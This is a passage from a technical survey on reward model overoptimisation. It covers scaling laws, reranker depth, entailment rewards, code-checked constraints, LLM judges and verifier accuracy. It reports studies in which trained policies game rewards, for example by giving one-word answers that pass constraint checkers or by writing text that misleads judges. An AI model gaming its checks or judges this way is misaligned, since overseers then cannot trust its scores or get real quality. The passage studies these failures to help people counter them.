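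Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection because it changes the policy. Responses that were too rare to appear in any test set can become the usual output.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a policy against a reward model at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score. All the reward models were GPT-3-style decoders with a scalar head.

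They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and under the original one. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. Suppose a share $u$ of the policy's responses score below a given response. That response wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score below it, so best-of-n makes it $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

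$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 1.8 for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$, so each further unit takes nearly three times as many samples.

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

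Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect on where the gold score peaks and how high. In an invented case with $\alpha = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 1,400 samples (a divergence of 6.25) to about 43, and lowers the peak score by a third.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

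Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score. These methods use the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues compared with scalar heads.

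#### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a share $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

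$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Further optimisation stops helping once the divergence $K$ exceeds $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. More data raises the limit slowly, and going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly $\log n - 1$, the rule implies that a developer can increase $n$ roughly in proportion to $M$.

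The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

The bound holds however the proxy learns from the comparisons, but it assumes that rewards are independent, so learning that one response is good gives no information about responses outside the comparisons. A real detector has knowledge from pretraining and can recognise a price it has never seen in a labelled pair. Its architecture could still affect how well it does that.

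### Scoring more search results

Reranking works much like best-of-n sampling. The reranker scores retrieved documents as a reward model scores samples, and it ranks the highest-scoring document first. Reranking more documents should therefore help until documents that the reranker badly overrates start to reach the top.

*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested rerankers on far more documents than usual. The gains shrank as the number of documents rose, and past a certain point the results got worse. The rerankers often gave high scores to documents unrelated to the query.

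Reranking is a harsher test than best-of-n in one respect. Samples from a policy are equally good on average, but a search engine has already ranked its documents, so those further down the list are less likely to be relevant. Reranking more documents therefore adds opportunities for error faster than it adds relevant documents.

The best depth also varies by query. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, reranked up to 1,000 keyword search results for each of 1,000 queries, with a language model judging relevance. Results for some queries kept improving with depth, while others ended up worse than the original keyword ranking. Picking the best depth for each query with hindsight improved the results by more than 7% and cut the average depth to a fifth. That gain is probably inflated, because choosing the best of many depths after seeing the scores is a kind of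 best-of-n and picks up lucky results. A more realistic method predicted the depth from the quality of the keyword ranking, again judged by a language model. It matched full reranking with an average of 331 documents instead of 1,000.

Other recent results are more encouraging:

- In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before ranking. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raised its nDCG from 33 to 40, with gains at every step.
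- *RidgeRank* (2026) reranks images of documents. With one base model, its score rose from 65.2 with five candidates to 71.1 with 20, then slipped to 70.5 with 100. With another, it was still rising at 100.
- *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) compared 50 candidates with 100. The cost about doubled, and the differences in quality were too small to be sure of their direction.

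In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the gains levelled off or reversed after 30 to 40 documents. The paper's reranker processes all the documents at once, so the long input, rather than selection, may have caused this.

Better rerankers seem to remain reliable with more candidates, much as Gao and colleagues' larger proxies did with more optimisation. But 100 candidates is a mild test, because a training run produces far more responses.

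### Entailment as a reward

Natural language inference (NLI) models have also served as rewards. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summariser when an NLI model predicted that the source entailed the summary. A penalty kept the trained model close to the original summariser. People rated the new summaries as more faithful, but the summaries also tended to be shorter and to copy more of the source's wording.

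Both habits are easy ways to earn the reward. The report in the worked example certainly entails "The company opened a second distribution centre in March". Any further sentence risks a mistake, and entailment doesn't measure what the summary leaves out.

A ban has the same weakness as a reward. A response can't mention prices if it hardly mentions anything.

### Even exact checkers can be gamed

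A summary that reads only "The company had a good year" is formal, has fewer than 100 words and gives no prices, so even a perfect detector would give it full marks on the three-item checklist.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models gave poor answers that still passed the checks on IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that code can check. Three language model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request an average quality score of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model gave a one-word answer and five digits. This response passed the checker, but its quality score was only 2.00. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

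Training a model only to pass code checks can lower the quality of its responses. Yoon and colleagues trained five model set-ups, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only code checks as the reward. The average share of prompts on which a model met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality dropped by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, and by 1.26 points on prompts that the model had already passed before training.

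They explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request without its constraints $c$, and $y$ the response. Then

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The reward uses the checkers as a proxy for the first term, how well the response fits the constraints, but has no proxy for the second, how natural the response is as an answer to the request.

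Adding the second term directly caused a new problem. A bonus for every increase in likelihood led the policy to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. The method that worked, called CALIF, sets limits. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-likelihoods per token of these two answers, given only the request, are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. With $r$ for the checkers' reward and $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of a new response, the final reward is

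$$
\begin{cases}
r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\
r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0\\
0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1
\end{cases}
$$

A response in the middle range that meets no constraint gets nothing. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Reward | Prompts with constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
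| Code checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five set-ups, CALIF raised the share of prompts with all constraints met to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. Training on code checks alone raised that share by more than twice as much, but some of its gain came from responses that barely answered the request. On other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on code checks alone did so in only 14.

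A stronger penalty for divergence was no substitute. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty until the Qwen3 model kept its original quality, the share of prompts whose constraints it met rose by less than a percentage point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such a penalty works like stopping training early.

A bonus for responses that a language model judged to be good generally produced higher scores for quality than CALIF, though the judge used the same prompt as the final quality test. CALIF did better on most of the other measures and needs no judge. CALIF's success shows that the missing part of a reward doesn't have to come from a better detector.

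### Code for some constraints and a model for the rest

Another remedy is to check more of what the instruction asks for. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to check everything else, such as style and content. The reward is the average of the two verdicts.

They first tested this division on pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint. When code could check the broken constraint, code picked the right response 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. When checking the constraint required understanding, code scored 13.2% and QwQ 48.1%. Scores this far below 50% suggest that ties counted as errors. Combining the two gave 58.1% overall, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for QwQ alone.

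Peng and colleagues then trained on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints. One model, the supervised version of Tülu 3, improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, which tests constraints that code can check, and from 62.0% to 68.6% on FollowBench, which also tests constraints on style and situation. Training with only one of the two verifiers worked noticeably less well.

Answer quality held up better than under code checks alone. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers, the Tülu model rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, and a second model fell only slightly, from 16.6% to 15.5%. The constraints on style and content may have kept the policy from giving empty answers. The Tülu model also had plenty of room to improve because it had received no preference training.

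A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on QwQ's verdicts gave about the same results as QwQ, so this task doesn't seem to need a very large model.

The mixture can still be exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately reproduced reward hacking with language model judges, including on Peng and colleagues' training instructions. Models that learned to exploit the judge did worse on instruction following than models from a clean training run. Some of them scored hardly any lower on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, perhaps because its judge rewards the same tricks.

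### Scalar models and generative judges as rewards

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same mathematics problems and changing only the reward. None of the reward models had access to the correct answers. The last column shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

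| Reward model | Type | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 35.2% |
| Athene | Scalar | 8B | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | Scalar | 8B | 36.0% |
| AceMath | Scalar | 7B | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Generative | 8B | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Generative | 1.7B | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Generative | 120B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Generative | 32B | 41.9% |
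| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | Generative | 32B | 43.4% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that language models make better rewards than scalar models. The table supports this for the models they used, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the output format. In the closest comparison, between two rewards built on Llama 3.1 8B, the scalar model did slightly better, 36.0% to 35.7%. The generative judges that did well are newer models with strong reasoning.

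Size isn't the whole explanation either. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own policy's answers and beat scalar models more than four times as large, probably because it could work through the mathematics.

The gap was smaller in ordinary chat. When Qwen3-1.7B judged pairs of its own responses, the trained policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.0% with the Skywork scalar model. With the policy's thinking mode off, the win rates were 41.4% and 34.9%, but another scalar model, Athene, reached 37.7%. Qwen3-1.7B as judge compared responses with each other, while the scalar models scored them one at a time. RRC's results showed that turning verdicts into win counts can matter as much as the choice of model.

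#### Does reasoning make a judge harder to exploit?

Studies of generative judges disagree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that policies easily exploited judges that didn't reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with a stronger judge, but partly by learning to write text that misled it too. Even text with no real content can sway generative judges.

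*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the opposite result for short stories. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that only gave an answer produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. By the end of training, the reasoning judges' policies had also fallen 130 Elo points from their peak, compared with 60 for the answer-only judges' policies.

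This reversal should be interpreted cautiously, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods and the gold model that rated the policies was itself an answer-only judge from the same family. Another judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the answer-only set-up in 42, close to an even split. The higher ratings also didn't mean more variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only set-up began with the same line.

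Differences in subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. Reasoning gives a judge something to check in mathematics, but LitBench suggests that it adds little when the judge evaluates fiction.

#### Robustness differs within each type

Scalar models vary a good deal. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good response and one altered to exploit a reward model. The models' average rates of scoring the good response higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

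Training can make a scalar model more robust without changing its decoder. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the final vector into two parts, only one of which the reward head can use. Training pushes features such as length and flattery into the other part. The paper reports better policies as well as more accurate rewards.

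In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the policy eventually exploited both process reward models tested, but it took much longer to exploit the one trained without step labels, so the training method apparently affects how long a reward model resists exploitation.

### Choosing a detector by its test accuracy

A verifier's test accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on problems whose answers are equations, sets or other mathematical objects, using three verifiers that compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The test in the middle column has 168 human-labelled cases.

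| Verifier | Agreement with people | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 |
| Rule-based checker | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The test makes the rule-based checker look worse than it is, because it includes only cases where the checker disagreed with OpenAI's o3, and o3 was usually right. Even so, the verifier that agreed with people on 83% of cases left the policy worse than before training. When the answers were simple numbers, all three verifiers worked about equally well.

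The kind of error a verifier makes probably matters more than the number of errors. About 17% of the answers that the small verifier accepted on the test were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy can learn to produce answers that a verifier wrongly accepts, while wrong rejections lower its reward without giving it anything to exploit. Missed violations are therefore more dangerous than false alarms when training against a violation detector, even if false alarms are the greater nuisance in use.

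More training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared versions of one reasoning judge saved at different points in training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

A better test would use responses from the policy that the detector will train. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three copies of their 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from different models. The policy scored 43.4% on the mathematics competitions when it was trained with the copy that had learned from its own answers. It scored 41.1% with the copy trained on a Llama model's answers and 40.4% with the copy trained on a larger Qwen model's answers, both below the 41.9% it scored with the judge that had no special training. All three copies had become more accurate on tests drawn from their own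 training data.
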